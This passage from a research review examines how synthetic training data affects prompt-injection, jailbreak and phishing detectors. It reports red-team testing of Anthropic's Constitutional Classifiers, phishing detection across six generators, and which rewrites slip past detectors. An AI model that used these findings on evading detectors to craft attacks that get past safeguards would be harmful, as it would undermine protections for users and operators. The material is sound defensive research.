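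In another experiment, Zhang and Pavlick selected synthetic examples so that every "yes" example had complete word overlap and no other example did. Accuracy on the HANS examples designed to expose this shortcut fell towards zero. The same generator had written both synthetic datasets, so the drop came from the link between the cue and the label. This is the strongest evidence in these studies for controlling that link, although the experiment involved one older model, and the cue was word overlap, not a generator's style.

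The fake-news experiment described earlier supports the same conclusion. The cue in that case was authorship itself, and adding machine-paraphrased real news corrected most of the false alarms without a second generator.

### Better prompts and pipelines with one generator

A developer can also reduce the authorship term by making the generator write more like the people who wrote the benign texts. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) describes such a system at JPMorgan Chase. A generator writes attacks. A second model receives a real text and a synthetic one, guesses which is which, and explains its guess. A third model uses the explanations to rewrite the generator's prompt, and the cycle repeats until there is little left to improve.

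The researchers trained one small detector for prompt injection and another for questions outside an application's permitted topics. They compared the full process with a single round of generation, using tests that contained only real queries labelled by people. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes.

| Detector | Single round: macro F1 | Single round: accuracy | Full process: macro F1 | Full process: accuracy |
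|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Off-topic questions | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

The off-topic test had 154 permitted questions and 46 off-topic ones. A detector that never raised an alarm would have a macro F1 of 0.44, so the detector trained on a single round of generation was almost useless. It may have learned the generator's style and treated all human writing as safe, or the first-round questions may have been poor examples of off-topic requests. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The tests were also small and came from one company.

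In both training sets, all the attacks were synthetic and all the benign texts were real, so authorship still predicted the label. When Lakara and colleagues let the process revise the second model's prompt as well, the model's task gradually changed from identifying the synthetic text to identifying the harmful one, because these were the same text in every pair. They fixed the prompt to prevent this, but synthetic benign examples would have addressed the cause.

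In *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing*, O'Neill, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) have one generator write both safe and unsafe examples from the same policy. The policy describes the task, lists allowed and disallowed behaviour, and may include examples. The generator writes a reason for each label and later reviews its own judgements. For an initial training set, Llama 3 70B wrote a million examples covering 251,000 policies.

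The simplest detectors in the study, each trained for a single policy, allow the cleanest comparison between synthetic and real data. Across seven public benchmarks, their average F1 was 82.0 out of 100 when trained on synthetic data and 84.2 when trained on real data. One content-moderation benchmark accounts for the whole difference, and without it the averages are 83.9 and 83.8. On the two prompt-injection benchmarks, the detectors scored 80.1 and 92.7 with synthetic data, compared with 82.2 and 91.2 with real data.

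The best detectors did even better, scoring 90.8 with synthetic data and 90.6 with real data, but both had first trained on the million synthetic examples. The input format for that first stage included the generator's reason for the label, and the paper's example reason calls the prompt unsafe. If the test inputs also included these reasons, they would have revealed the answers.

These results suggest that one generator with a detailed policy can produce training data about as useful as a benchmark's own. They don't show how much of that usefulness comes from having the same model write both classes. O'Neill and colleagues also gave the generator unsafe examples to match some benchmarks, so the synthetic data depended partly on existing data.

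### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have had the most extensive human testing of any detector discussed here. Sharma and colleagues do not name the model that generated the training data, and say they withhold some details for security. They used a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write reference answers for grading jailbreaks, so the training data probably also came from Anthropic's own models. Adding kinds of transformation beyond translation and paraphrasing generally improved detection.

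An experiment by Sharma and colleagues came close to testing the effect of authorship. They removed the synthetic harmless examples and kept a fixed collection of other harmless texts. Restoring the synthetic examples improved detection by over 40% at a fixed limit on false alarms. They attribute the improvement to a clearer boundary between harmful and harmless content, though balancing authorship may also have helped.

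Another test favours their explanation. The synthetic harmless examples covered harmless chemistry, other harmless subjects and harmful subjects outside chemistry. Removing any one of these groups made detection worse, even though the same model had written the rest. If only authorship mattered, the remaining examples should have been enough.

In the first round of human testing, about 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. None succeeded, but this early version was so strict that it would have refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and blocked over 95% of jailbreaks in an automated test, though human testers had not specifically targeted it.

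*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports further tests of detectors trained with the same synthetic-data method. It counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Testers' attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate detectors for requests and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
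| One detector that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

Four of the 13 vulnerabilities in the first system and one of the two in the second were universal jailbreaks. Testers found no universal jailbreaks in the final system after about 1,700 hours, and it flagged only 0.05% of real traffic. The vulnerability rates for the last two systems are based on very few vulnerabilities, so the difference between them may be due to chance.

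A detector that only recognised its generator's style would be unlikely to perform this well against human attackers. The results therefore show that developers can build a strong detector without mixing providers. Synthetic data doesn't fully explain the results, because the later detectors were also trained on some of the testers' own exchanges. The improvements from one system to the next also came largely from reading requests and replies together and from using the protected model's internal activations. Neither paper compares one generator with several, so a mixture might have worked even better.

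## Evidence on whether detectors react to which model wrote an attack

The argument for mixing generators depends on detectors reacting differently to attacks written by different models. A classifier trained to identify the author of a text can usually do so, but a phishing detector might ignore the signs that classifier uses. The disputed point is whether changing the generator changes what a detector catches if the attack's purpose and the instructions stay the same.

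If a detector misses more attacks from one generator than from another, there are two possible reasons. The detector may react to the generator's style, or one generator's attacks may be harder to recognise by their content. In the worked example, generator A wrote the training attacks, and the alarm threshold is 0.7. An attack by generator B with a content ratio of 5 but without A's stock phrase scores 0.68. If style plays no part but B wrote a vaguer attack, with a content ratio of 2, it scores 0.67. The detector misses the attack in both cases, and we can't tell from the score which reason applies.

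### Ten phishing detectors and six generators

The most direct evidence comes from *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025; revised August 2026), a review of phishing written by language models. The researchers tested five detectors from academic papers and five that they class as industrial, running each as released, without retraining or adapting it.

For one part of the test, the researchers rebuilt an automated workflow from earlier research, in which a language model helps write the prompts for phishing. They changed only the model, using six from six providers. The table gives each detector's MCC, on which guessing scores 0. The last row gives the averages of the other rows.

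| Detector | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Claude | DeepSeek | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| T5-Phishing | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.24 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.15 |
| PiMRef | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| ScamLLM | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| SecureNet | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Email Agent | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
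| Rspamd | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| SpamScanner | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| PhishingV3 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Average | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

SecureNet did more than three times as well on Llama's phishing as on Claude's. PhishingV3 did about equally well on five generators but was almost useless on DeepSeek. Email Agent's performance hardly varied between generators. Several detectors did badly on every generator, perhaps because the test lacked some of the signals that a working mail filter uses.

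MCC also depends on how a detector treats benign texts, so paired tests on the phishing texts alone are cleaner evidence. Chen and colleagues used Cochran's Q test, which checks whether the share of successes differs between matched sets, to compare each detector's results on the same inputs across the six generators. Changing the generator made a statistically significant difference to the detection rate of all ten detectors. Statistical significance doesn't show how large a difference is, but some were very large. SecureNet caught only 7.4% of DeepSeek's phishing, while XGBoost caught 87.8%.

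XGBoost's MCC on DeepSeek was only 0.20, so its high recall doesn't make it the better detector. If the test had equal numbers of phishing and benign texts, this recall and MCC would mean that XGBoost also flagged about 72% of the benign ones.

### Whether some generators are simply harder

The table shows little sign that any one generator's phishing is harder to recognise in general. If it were, all the detectors should do worse on it, but each of the six generators accounts for at least one detector's lowest score. The average scores also vary much less between generators than the scores of individual detectors such as SecureNet or T5-Phishing do.

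A rough calculation from the table supports the same conclusion. Differences between generators that are shared by all ten detectors account for only about 8% of the variation in MCC around each detector's own average. This is no more than chance would produce if the generators had no common difference in difficulty. The rest of the variation is specific to particular combinations of detector and generator, though it includes sampling error.

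A detector's result on one generator is therefore a poor predictor of its result on another. But detectors can score similarly on models from different providers. For nine of the ten detectors, the scores on Llama and Ministral differ by less than 0.07, even though Meta and Mistral trained these models separately. T5-Phishing did moderately well on the three proprietary models and worse than guessing on the three with downloadable weights, while Rspamd showed the opposite pattern. A developer who added Ministral to a dataset written by Llama might gain less than they would expect from adding a second provider.

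These results rule out a simple ranking of generators by difficulty, but differences in content could still explain them. One detector may rely on urgent language and another on requests to log in. If generators differ in how often they include each, the hardest generator can vary from one detector to another, even if no detector is reacting to a generator's style.

Chen and colleagues found differences of this kind even though the models had received the same prompts. They counted eight features of the phishing messages, and all eight varied significantly between generators. For example, 37.1% of GPT-5.4's messages directed the reader to a link or page, compared with 83.6% of Gemini's. The share of messages asking the reader to click or open something ranged from 23.0% to 59.5%.

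These features also mattered for detection. Chen and colleagues took the messages that SecureNet caught and compared those PhishingV3 missed with those it also caught. Across five generators, the missed messages were less likely to contain urgent language (by 23 to 41 percentage points), mention a login or account (17 to 34 points), or ask for information (17 to 28 points). Conversational wording, which is closer to pure style, differed by less than 4 points, and the difference was not significant. The researchers left out DeepSeek because PhishingV3's results on it were too lopsided for a comparison.

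PhishingV3 therefore seems to depend on how openly a message makes its demand, which favours the content-based explanation. Urgency is a borderline case because a message can be phishing without it.

### Changing the instruction instead of the generator

How a developer asks for a rewrite can matter as much as which model they choose. In another paired test, Chen and colleagues compared three ways to rewrite the same 1,600 phishing messages. One mainly replaced words with synonyms, another followed fixed rules, and the third let the model rewrite fairly freely as long as names and other details stayed consistent.

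The detectors' results again differed significantly. ScamLLM's MCC was 0.57 on the synonym versions and 0.01 on the free rewrites. SecureNet's fell from 0.74 to 0.46, while SpamAssassin's rose from 0.23 to 0.42. These gaps are as large as many of those between generators. Requests to log in or submit information were over 30 percentage points less common in the free rewrites that SecureNet and PhishingV3 missed than in those they caught, although the rewriting was meant to preserve each message's purpose.

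*Phishing Detection in the Gen-AI Era* (2025) also found that the prompt matters. Every detector it tested did worse after a language model had rephrased the phishing, and the decline was greater when the prompt included examples. The free rewriting method comes from an earlier study by Afane and colleagues. According to *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, that study found that Gmail's spam filter, SpamAssassin, Proofpoint and simpler statistical classifiers were all substantially less accurate on rephrased e-mails.

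Neither result compares generators, but they show why a difference between two public datasets, one written by GPT-4 and the other by Llama, is weak evidence that the models themselves differ. Unless both models started from the same messages and followed the same instruction, the generation method could explain the whole difference.

### Human-written and model-written phishing

Chen and colleagues collected human-written and model-written texts, and nine of the ten detectors had a lower Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) on the model-written ones. SecureNet, which scored highest on human-written phishing, fell from 0.78 to 0.53. Only Email Agent improved, from 0.22 to 0.27. The human-written and model-written texts came from different datasets, so Chen and colleagues do not attribute the whole drop to authorship.

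Their analysis of persuasion suggests one way authorship could contribute. A classifier scored each text for six principles of persuasion, such as appeals to authority and attempts to be liked, and the researchers examined the principles in pairs. In human writing, phishing scored higher than benign text for every pair they reported. In model-written text, phishing scored slightly higher for only two pairs, benign text scored slightly higher for twelve, and seven showed no significant difference.

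The reason is that models made benign text more persuasive too. For each pair p of principles, the study calculates

κ(p) = δ_phishing(p) − δ_benign(p)

where δ is the median score in model-written text minus the median in human-written text of the same class. A positive κ would mean that model writing raises persuasion more in phishing than elsewhere. For the measure based only on being liked, the median rose by 0.699 in phishing and 0.807 in benign text, so κ was −0.108. For the pair of authority and reciprocity, meaning appeals to return a favour, the rises were 0.173 and 0.265.

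A persuasive tone therefore comes partly from the model that wrote the message. A detector that learned from human mail to associate this tone with phishing would lose a useful cue on model-written mail, and might flag harmless messages that a model had polished. The effect would vary between detectors. When model-written phishing emails scored higher for being liked, SecureNet tended to miss more of them, while XGBoost and Rspamd tended to miss fewer.

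### Why the phishing results don't establish the cause

The paired tests show that detectors are sensitive to which model wrote an attack, but not that training on one model's output caused this sensitivity, because Chen and colleagues tested the detectors as they were. The detectors differ in design as well as in training data, and some of the training data are undisclosed. SecureNet may do well on Llama's attacks because its training data resemble them, or because their demands are worded in a way that any similar detector would pick up.

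The spam filters Rspamd and SpamAssassin rely largely on rules rather than on training with synthetic attacks, yet their scores still varied with the model that wrote the attack. SpamAssassin's MCC ranged from 0.10 to 0.36 and Rspamd's from 0 to 0.32. A filter can therefore react to the generator without having been trained on attacks from a single model. A detector trained only on phishing written by people could also do so, if some models write more like people than others.

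To show that the training data is responsible, a researcher would have to train the same detector on different generators' attacks and test each version on the same set. If there were single-generator bias, each version would detect attacks from its training generator better than attacks from other generators, by a wider margin than versions trained on other generators' attacks do.

### Game adjudicators and attacks by three models

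A study of a different task shows that an attack's difficulty can easily be mistaken for an effect of which model wrote it. In *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) had language models referee a role-playing game. The referee reads a description of a situation and a player's statement, then decides whether the player must roll dice or succeeds automatically. An attack is a statement that tries to talk the referee out of a required roll.

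GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each wrote 1,792 examples, of which 1,536 required a roll. Each situation came with four statements by the player. One was plain, and the others claimed expertise, offered spurious reasoning or played down the risk. People who run or play the game checked the examples. The researchers then tested 22 models as referees and defined the failure rate (FR) as

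FR = (false passes + false checks) / all examples

A false pass means skipping a required roll, which corresponds to a detector missing an attack. A false check means calling for an unnecessary roll, like a false alarm. The averages by generator agree with the study's false-pass rates, so they appear to cover only examples that required a roll.

Referees failed on 17.00% of Gemini's examples and 2.11% of GPT's. The overall average implies a rate of about 8.7% for Claude's. These rates don't follow length, because Claude wrote by far the longest statements but had the middle failure rate. Its spurious arguments averaged 61.7 tokens, compared with 32.5 for Gemini's and 26.0 for GPT's.

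The eightfold gap between Gemini and GPT is weaker evidence that the author matters than it looks, because each generator also wrote its own situations, and Gemini's may have been less clear about whether a roll was needed. Chen, Shen and colleagues point this out and note that referees also failed more often on Gemini's plain statements, which contain no persuasion. The last row of the table is calculated from the other two.

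| | Written by Gemini | Written by GPT |
|---|---|---|
| All statements | 17.00% | 2.11% |
| Plain statements | 6.71% | 0.34% |
| Persuasive statements | 20.4% | 2.7% |

The data don't show which model wrote the more effective statements. Gemini's persuasion added 13.7 percentage points to the failure rate and GPT's added 2.4, which suggests that Gemini was more persuasive. But Gemini's persuasion multiplied the failure rate by 3 and GPT's by about 8, which suggests the opposite. Subtracting the plain rate may not remove the effect of the situations, because persuasion may work mainly on situations that are already doubtful, and Gemini seems to have written more of those.

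The study does give useful evidence on another question, whether models are especially vulnerable to attacks from their own family. The raw figures are misleading because they also depend on how strong each family's attacks were overall. GPT models failed on 3.53% of GPT's attacks and 19.30% of the others, but GPT's attacks were weak against every model. Gemini models looked vulnerable to their own family because Gemini's attacks were strong against every model.

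The researchers therefore adjusted for each generator's strength and each family's robustness. Their figures can be used to roughly reproduce the adjustment for GPT. GPT models failed on about 14.0% of all the attacks, and GPT-written attacks were 0.23 times as effective as the average (2.11/9.26). GPT models would therefore be expected to fail on about 3.2% of GPT-written attacks (14.0% × 0.23), which is close to the actual 3.53%. The study reports ratios of actual to expected failures of 1.11 for GPT, 0.88 for Claude and 1.11 for Gemini, and finds no systematic family effect.

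This is mildly reassuring for developers who build a detector from one provider's model and test it on attacks by another model from that provider. But the evidence covers only three families, and the referees were given instructions rather than trained on attacks. A detector fine-tuned on its own family's attacks could behave differently.

### Persuasive jailbreaks grouped by model

For jailbreaks, the closest comparison is in *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026), which mainly studies MTK, a detector introduced in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026). MTK passes a prompt through a language model and, at each layer, ranks a bank of known benign and malicious prompts by how close their activations are to the new prompt's. It flags the new prompt if the ranks of the nearest benign prompts change in an unusual way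 from layer to layer.

The attacks included three sets of persuasive paraphrases, which are harmful requests reworded to sound justified or appealing. Tehabsim and colleagues call the sets "generator-specific" and label them GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2. The table gives the share of each set that MTK caught with its threshold set to flag about 5% of harmless prompts from real users. Each row uses a different model's activations, and the column headings give the number of prompts.

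| Model read by MTK | GPT-3.5 set (19) | GPT-4 set (44) | Llama-2 set (37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 74% | 68% | 24% |
| Llama-3 8B | 68% | 73% | 41% |
| Mistral 7B | 37% | 59% | 32% |
| Vicuna 7B | 53% | 48% | 27% |

In every row, MTK caught a smaller share of the Llama-2 set than of any other set. With Llama-2 7B, it caught 9 of the 37 prompts in that set and 30 of the 44 in the GPT-4 set, a 44-point gap that is too large to put down to chance. With Vicuna, the gap is 21 points and could easily be much smaller in a larger sample. The four rows appear to use the same prompts, so they don't independently confirm the pattern.

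These differences barely show up in AUROC. With Llama-2 7B, AUROC was 0.951 on the GPT-4 set and 0.916 on the Llama-2 set, even though recall at the chosen threshold differed by 44 points.

The labels may name the models under attack rather than the models that wrote the paraphrases. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024), which introduced these paraphrases, reports its results by target model, and its targets include the same three models. If the labels also name targets, the sets differ in their targets rather than their generators, and the table is not evidence about generators.

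Even if the labels do refer to the models that wrote the attacks, single-generator training can't explain the gaps. MTK learns what is normal from benign prompts alone, so it could not have learned one generator's jailbreaks. As with the spam filters, the attacks must differ in some way that affects a detector that never trained on such data.

A separate experiment by Tehabsim and colleagues shows that changing the form of the attacks in a detector's data can change which attacks it catches. They replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts in the form of one particular jailbreak. With Llama-3, detection of that jailbreak rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven kinds of attack fell from 79% to 73%. Replacing the same prompts with ordinary malicious ones had almost no effect. With Mistral, however, the jailbreak prompts worsened detection of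 both that jailbreak and the other attacks. The experiment did not test the effect of changing which model generated the attacks.

### Separating style from difficulty

A better test would have several models rewrite the same set of attacks, preferably ones written by people, from the same instruction. This would avoid the problem in the game study, where each model invented its own situations. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) used part of this design by having GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B each write persuasive versions of the same 200 harmful requests, using the same five techniques. Those prompts were meant to test the safety of language models, but a developer could run detectors on prompts made this way.

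The generators should also rewrite a matched set of benign texts. If a detector gives higher scores to both the attacks and the benign texts from one generator, it is probably reacting to style. If only the attacks score differently, the generator has more likely changed how clearly they express their purpose. This comparison is imperfect because a model's style may change when it writes attacks, but it is more informative than recall alone.

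Detection rates for two generators are comparable only if their rewrites still work as attacks. Suppose a detector catches 80 of 100 rewrites by model A and 60 of 100 by model B. If 25 of B's rewrites have lost the harmful request and the detector correctly ignores them, it has caught 60 of B's 75 real attacks, which is also 80%. The apparent difference between the generators would then come entirely from B's failed rewrites.

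People can check whether a rewritten phishing message still seeks the same harmful action. A developer can run a rewritten prompt injection against a test application and see whether the model obeys it. Jailbreaks are harder to check because a model may comply without providing anything dangerous. Tehabsim and colleagues examined 40 responses that an automated judge had classed as harmful and found that only 3 met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

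The comparison should then include only the original attacks for which every generator produced a working rewrite. Otherwise, a generator that fails to rewrite the difficult attacks would be tested on an easier set. Working rewrites can still differ in strength, so the developer should also record how often each one succeeds and compare detection between rewrites with similar success rates.

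## Evidence on whether more generators improve detection of new attacks

The choice of generator affected what all ten phishing detectors in the *SoK* review caught, but this doesn't show that training on data from several generators would help. Testing that would require keeping the amount of training data fixed, varying the number of generators, and running each detector on new attacks. These attacks could come from a model that wasn't used to generate the training data, from people, or from real traffic collected after training. Using several generators might improve detection of attacks from one of these sources but not the others.

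Keeping the amount of data constant matters because a developer who adds a generator usually adds examples too. If recall rises when a dataset grows from 10,000 attacks written by one model to 40,000 written by four, the cause could be the variety of generators or just the larger number of examples.

### One source or four, with the same amount of data

In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) compared training data from one source with the same amount of data from four, but they trained models to write text rather than detect attacks. They started with Dolly, a public collection of about 15,000 questions and requests with human-written answers. They set aside about 1,500 for testing and had language models write new answers to the other 13,500.

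For the single-source data, one Llama model answered all the questions. For the multi-source data, the researchers split the questions at random into four equal parts and gave each to a different model. They did this with generators of three sizes.

| Size | Single source | Added for the multi-source data |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Falcon 3 10B |
| Medium | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral Large, Command R+ |
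| Large | Llama 3.1 405B | Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 |

They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the small generators' data, and Llama 3.1 70B on the data from generators of all three sizes. For comparison, they fine-tuned both models on the original human answers. The table gives three of their measures for each pair of datasets.

| Model trained, size of generators | Perplexity on human text: one source | Four sources | Harmful replies: one source | Four sources | Self-preference: one source | Four sources |
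|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, small | 11.04 | 6.88 | 66.3% | 59.4% | 0.193 | 0.159 |
| Llama 70B, small | 6.88 | 5.11 | 64.1% | 39.6% | 0.122 | 0.115 |
| Llama 70B, medium | 5.86 | 4.42 | 21.9% | 28.8% | 0.179 | 0.126 |
| Llama 70B, large | 5.71 | 4.86 | 30.1% | 50.8% | 0.149 | 0.122 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Schaffelder and Gatt used it to study distribution collapse, the narrowing of a model's output after training on machine-written text. In every pair, training on four sources gave lower perplexity on the held-out human answers than training on one. The 8B model had a perplexity of 8.33 before fine-tuning, which rose to 11.04 after training on one source and fell to 6.88 after training on four. Training on human answers reduced it to 4.34.

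The models' own output also narrowed less with four sources. To the original 8B model, the single-source version's text was slightly more predictable than its own (1.26 against 1.30), while the multi-source version's text was less predictable (1.38). Variety of wording mostly followed the same pattern, though some differences were not statistically significant. Variety of meaning did not change significantly.

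Schaffelder and Gatt tested adversarial robustness by combining 40 harmful requests with 28 known jailbreaks and counting the replies that a judge model rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for harm. Without fine-tuning, the 8B model gave such replies 38.0% of the time and the 70B model 14.1%. Using four small generators instead of one made harmful replies less common, but using four medium or large ones made them more common. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that data from each larger model may instill different safety habits, and that these conflict. The judge was Llama 3.1 70B, one of the two models they had fine-tuned, so its biases could have affected the ratings.

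Self-preference is a model's tendency to choose its own text over other models' text. The researchers measured it by having the fine-tuned models compare pairs of summaries of 100 news articles. Before fine-tuning, self-preference was 0.258 for the 8B model and 0.238 for the 70B model. Training on four sources reduced it slightly more than training on one, and training on human answers reduced it most, to −0.013 for the 8B model and 0.060 for the 70B model. When the models rated summaries one at a time, almost no self-preference remained.

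### What carries over to detectors

The perplexity results give some support for mixing generators. At the same data size, a model trained on four models' answers predicted human writing better than one trained on a single model's answers. Human-written attacks might likewise be more familiar to a detector trained on attacks from several generators.

But Dolly has no attack and benign classes, so nothing in the experiment corresponds to an authorship term. A model that predicts human answers well may still be poor at judging whether a human-written e-mail is phishing. The robustness results are even less relevant to detection, because they measure whether a model refuses a harmful request. They show that the effect of mixing can reverse when the generators change, so results from a detector experiment with only one set of generators could be misleading.

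The comparison also has a flaw that a detector experiment should avoid. Llama models wrote all the single-source data, and the models being trained were also Llamas, so the 8B model learned from its own output in the single-source condition and mostly from other models' output in the mixed condition. Data from Qwen alone might have worked as well as the mixture. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the number of sources from the effects of other differences between the models, such as safety training and style.

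All 12 generators in their data also share a clear artefact, which is that they write longer answers than people do. People's answers averaged 79 tokens, while the generators' averages ranged from 165 to 308. Since every generator averaged at least twice the human length, no mixture of them would match it.

### The scores of a detector trained on 74 generators

Ant Group's detector is the largest practical test of mixing generators. All four versions in *SingGuard-NSFA*, from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, had an F1 of at least 94% on the two tests from the developers' own pipeline. When it wrote out its reasoning, the 9B version scored 96.95% on requests and 98.31% on replies.

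The developers also built a cross-source test with attacks produced independently of the training data. They took 562 texts from five public agent-security benchmarks (AgentDojo, InjecAgent, AgentHarm, AgentDyn and ATBench) and added translations to bring the total to 3,435. The 9B version had an F1 of 91.29% on this test, compared with 84.67% for the best competing detector.

The decline from 96.95% looks modest because F1 doesn't reflect most of the change. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published precision, recall and class sizes.

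| 9B version | Own test of requests | Cross-source test |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 96.95% | 91.29% |
| Precision | 95.32% | 85.76% |
| Recall | 98.64% | 97.58% |
| False positive rate | about 4% | about 33% |
| F1 of a detector that flags everything | 63.4% | 80.5% |

Recall hardly changed, but the false positive rate rose about eightfold. Two-thirds of the cross-source texts are attacks, so false alarms have little effect on F1. The benign texts come from the same security benchmarks as the attacks and may be harder to classify than ordinary traffic. The best competing detector, AgentDoG1.5-FG, flagged about 73% of the benign texts.

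The cross-source test isn't completely independent of training either. The model that translated the training data also translated the test, and two of the seven models that voted on the test labels had checked the training labels. Each original text also appears in about six versions on average, so the results are less certain than a sample of 3,435 suggests.

The ablation experiments never vary the number of generators, so these scores can't show what the mixture contributed. Combining the two writing stages nearly doubled the number of examples but raised cross-source F1 by at most 0.84 points over the better stage. For the 4B and 9B versions, the combination scored slightly lower than the better stage. This suggests that more synthetic text from these generators added little.

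In the other experiment, the developers added small classifiers to Llama Guard 3, a Meta detector, and trained only those classifiers on the same data. F1 rose by 17.6 points on their own test of requests, which was built in the same way as the training data, but by only 3.0 points on the cross-source test. On the cross-source test, recall rose from 87.04% to 97.32%, while precision fell from 78.01% to 75.86%.

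### Detectors tested on an unfamiliar generator

Some studies train a detector on attacks from one generator and test it on attacks from another. They show how much performance is lost when the generator changes, which is the loss that mixing generators is meant to reduce, but they don't measure the effect of mixing.

*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found that detectors transferred much better between some pairs of models than others. A detector trained on text from Qwen-0.5B had an AUROC of 0.95 on text from Qwen-1.5B, a model from the same family, but only 0.52 on text from Google's Gemma, which is barely better than guessing. A detector trained on Gemma's text had an AUROC of 0.60 on text from Qwen-0.5B.

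These results favour mixing generators from different providers, since a detector trained only on Qwen text was useless on Gemma. However, training on distilgpt2, a small and much older model, gave an AUROC of 0.82 on Gemma, so a detector trained on a single unrelated generator can sometimes transfer fairly well. The texts appear to be models' replies to jailbreaks rather than the jailbreaks themselves. A model that refuses more often would produce different replies to the same attack, so part of the gap may come from how the models behave rather than how they write.

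*HalluPeer* (2026) found much less dependence on the generator in a different task, detecting false statements in reviews of scientific papers. The researchers trained detectors on errors that Qwen3-32B had inserted into reviews, then tested them on data generated by Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B using the same error types and procedure. Average F1 changed by 0.01 to 0.02 on the main task and generally by no more than 0.05 on the other two tasks.

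If attack detectors behaved like this, mixing generators would have little bias to correct. But the models inserted errors into existing reviews, which leaves less room for a generator's style than writing a whole phishing e-mail does. Using the same procedure for all three models could also have given their errors the same artefacts.

*HalluPeer* also tests a detector on real errors. Annotators found 20 false statements in 1,161 reviews from a 2024 conference. A detector trained only on synthetic errors caught all 20, but its false positive rate was 22.1%, so false alarms would far outnumber real errors in practice. The recall is also uncertain because there were so few cases. A detector that catches 86% of errors would still catch all 20 about one time in twenty.

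*GuardNet* concludes that adding datasets improved generalisation, and reports that stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, helped little. This is weak evidence that variety in general helps, because the datasets differed in language and attack technique as well as source, and the test had only 50 prompts, all written by a language model.

### How a leave-one-generator-out test works

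A leave-one-generator-out test measures dependence on the generator more systematically. A developer would run it as follows.

1. Give every generator the same attack types and instructions, and have each write the same number of attacks and hard negatives. Reserve some of each generator's texts for testing.
2. Choose one generator and remove all its texts from the training data, along with any texts that other generators wrote using its output as seeds.
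3. Train a detector on what remains, and set the alarm threshold on separate benign texts.
4. Measure recall on the reserved attacks by the chosen generator and the false positive rate on its hard negatives.
5. Train another detector on the same number of examples, this time with the chosen generator included, and repeat the measurements on the same reserved texts.
6. Do the same for every other generator, and report the largest loss as well as the average.

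The loss for a generator is the detector's recall on that generator's attacks when the training data includes the generator, minus its recall when the training data leaves it out. Without step 5, the developer couldn't tell whether the detector misses attacks because the generator is unfamiliar or because its attacks are harder to recognise.

Removing one model may not be enough when its provider supplied others, so it is safer to remove all of that provider's models together. The AUROC between the two Qwen models was 0.95, so a detector tested on one would look robust if the other stayed in the training data. Step 2 would be particularly difficult with Ant Group's data, because every generator worked from the others' attacks in the second writing stage. Removing a generator's own texts would leave many of its ideas in the data.

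### Why the test can flatter a detector

Moving from familiar machine-written attacks to human-written ones can reduce recall in two steps:

recall on training generators − recall on people = (recall on training generators − recall on an unseen generator) + (recall on an unseen generator − recall on people)

The leave-one-generator-out test measures only the first bracket. In the earlier example where every generator shared a stock phrase, all of the loss was in the second bracket, so the test would have measured no loss.

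Adding generators can make the test on a left-out generator easier to pass without improving the detector, because the left-out model is more likely to be closely related to one in the training data. A developer could see the loss on that model shrink as generators were added and conclude that mixing had solved the problem, while recall on human attacks stayed the same.

The test can also underestimate how well a detector finds new attacks if many of the left-out generator's attacks don't work, so developers should first check whether those attacks work, as in any comparison of generators.

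### Leaving out a dataset

Fomin ran a leave-one-dataset-out test on 18 datasets. This is harder than leaving out one generator because datasets differ in much more than their author, but those other differences also make the cause of a failure harder to identify.

The difference in AUROC that Fomin found was 8.4 percentage points with Llama-3.1-8B, 8.0 with Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 with Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 with Qwen-3.5-2B. Results for individual datasets could be erratic, so one left-out dataset is a poor basis for judging a training method. When Fomin left InjecAgent out of training, the classifier that used Llama's activations caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks and the one that used Qwen-3.5-2B's caught none.

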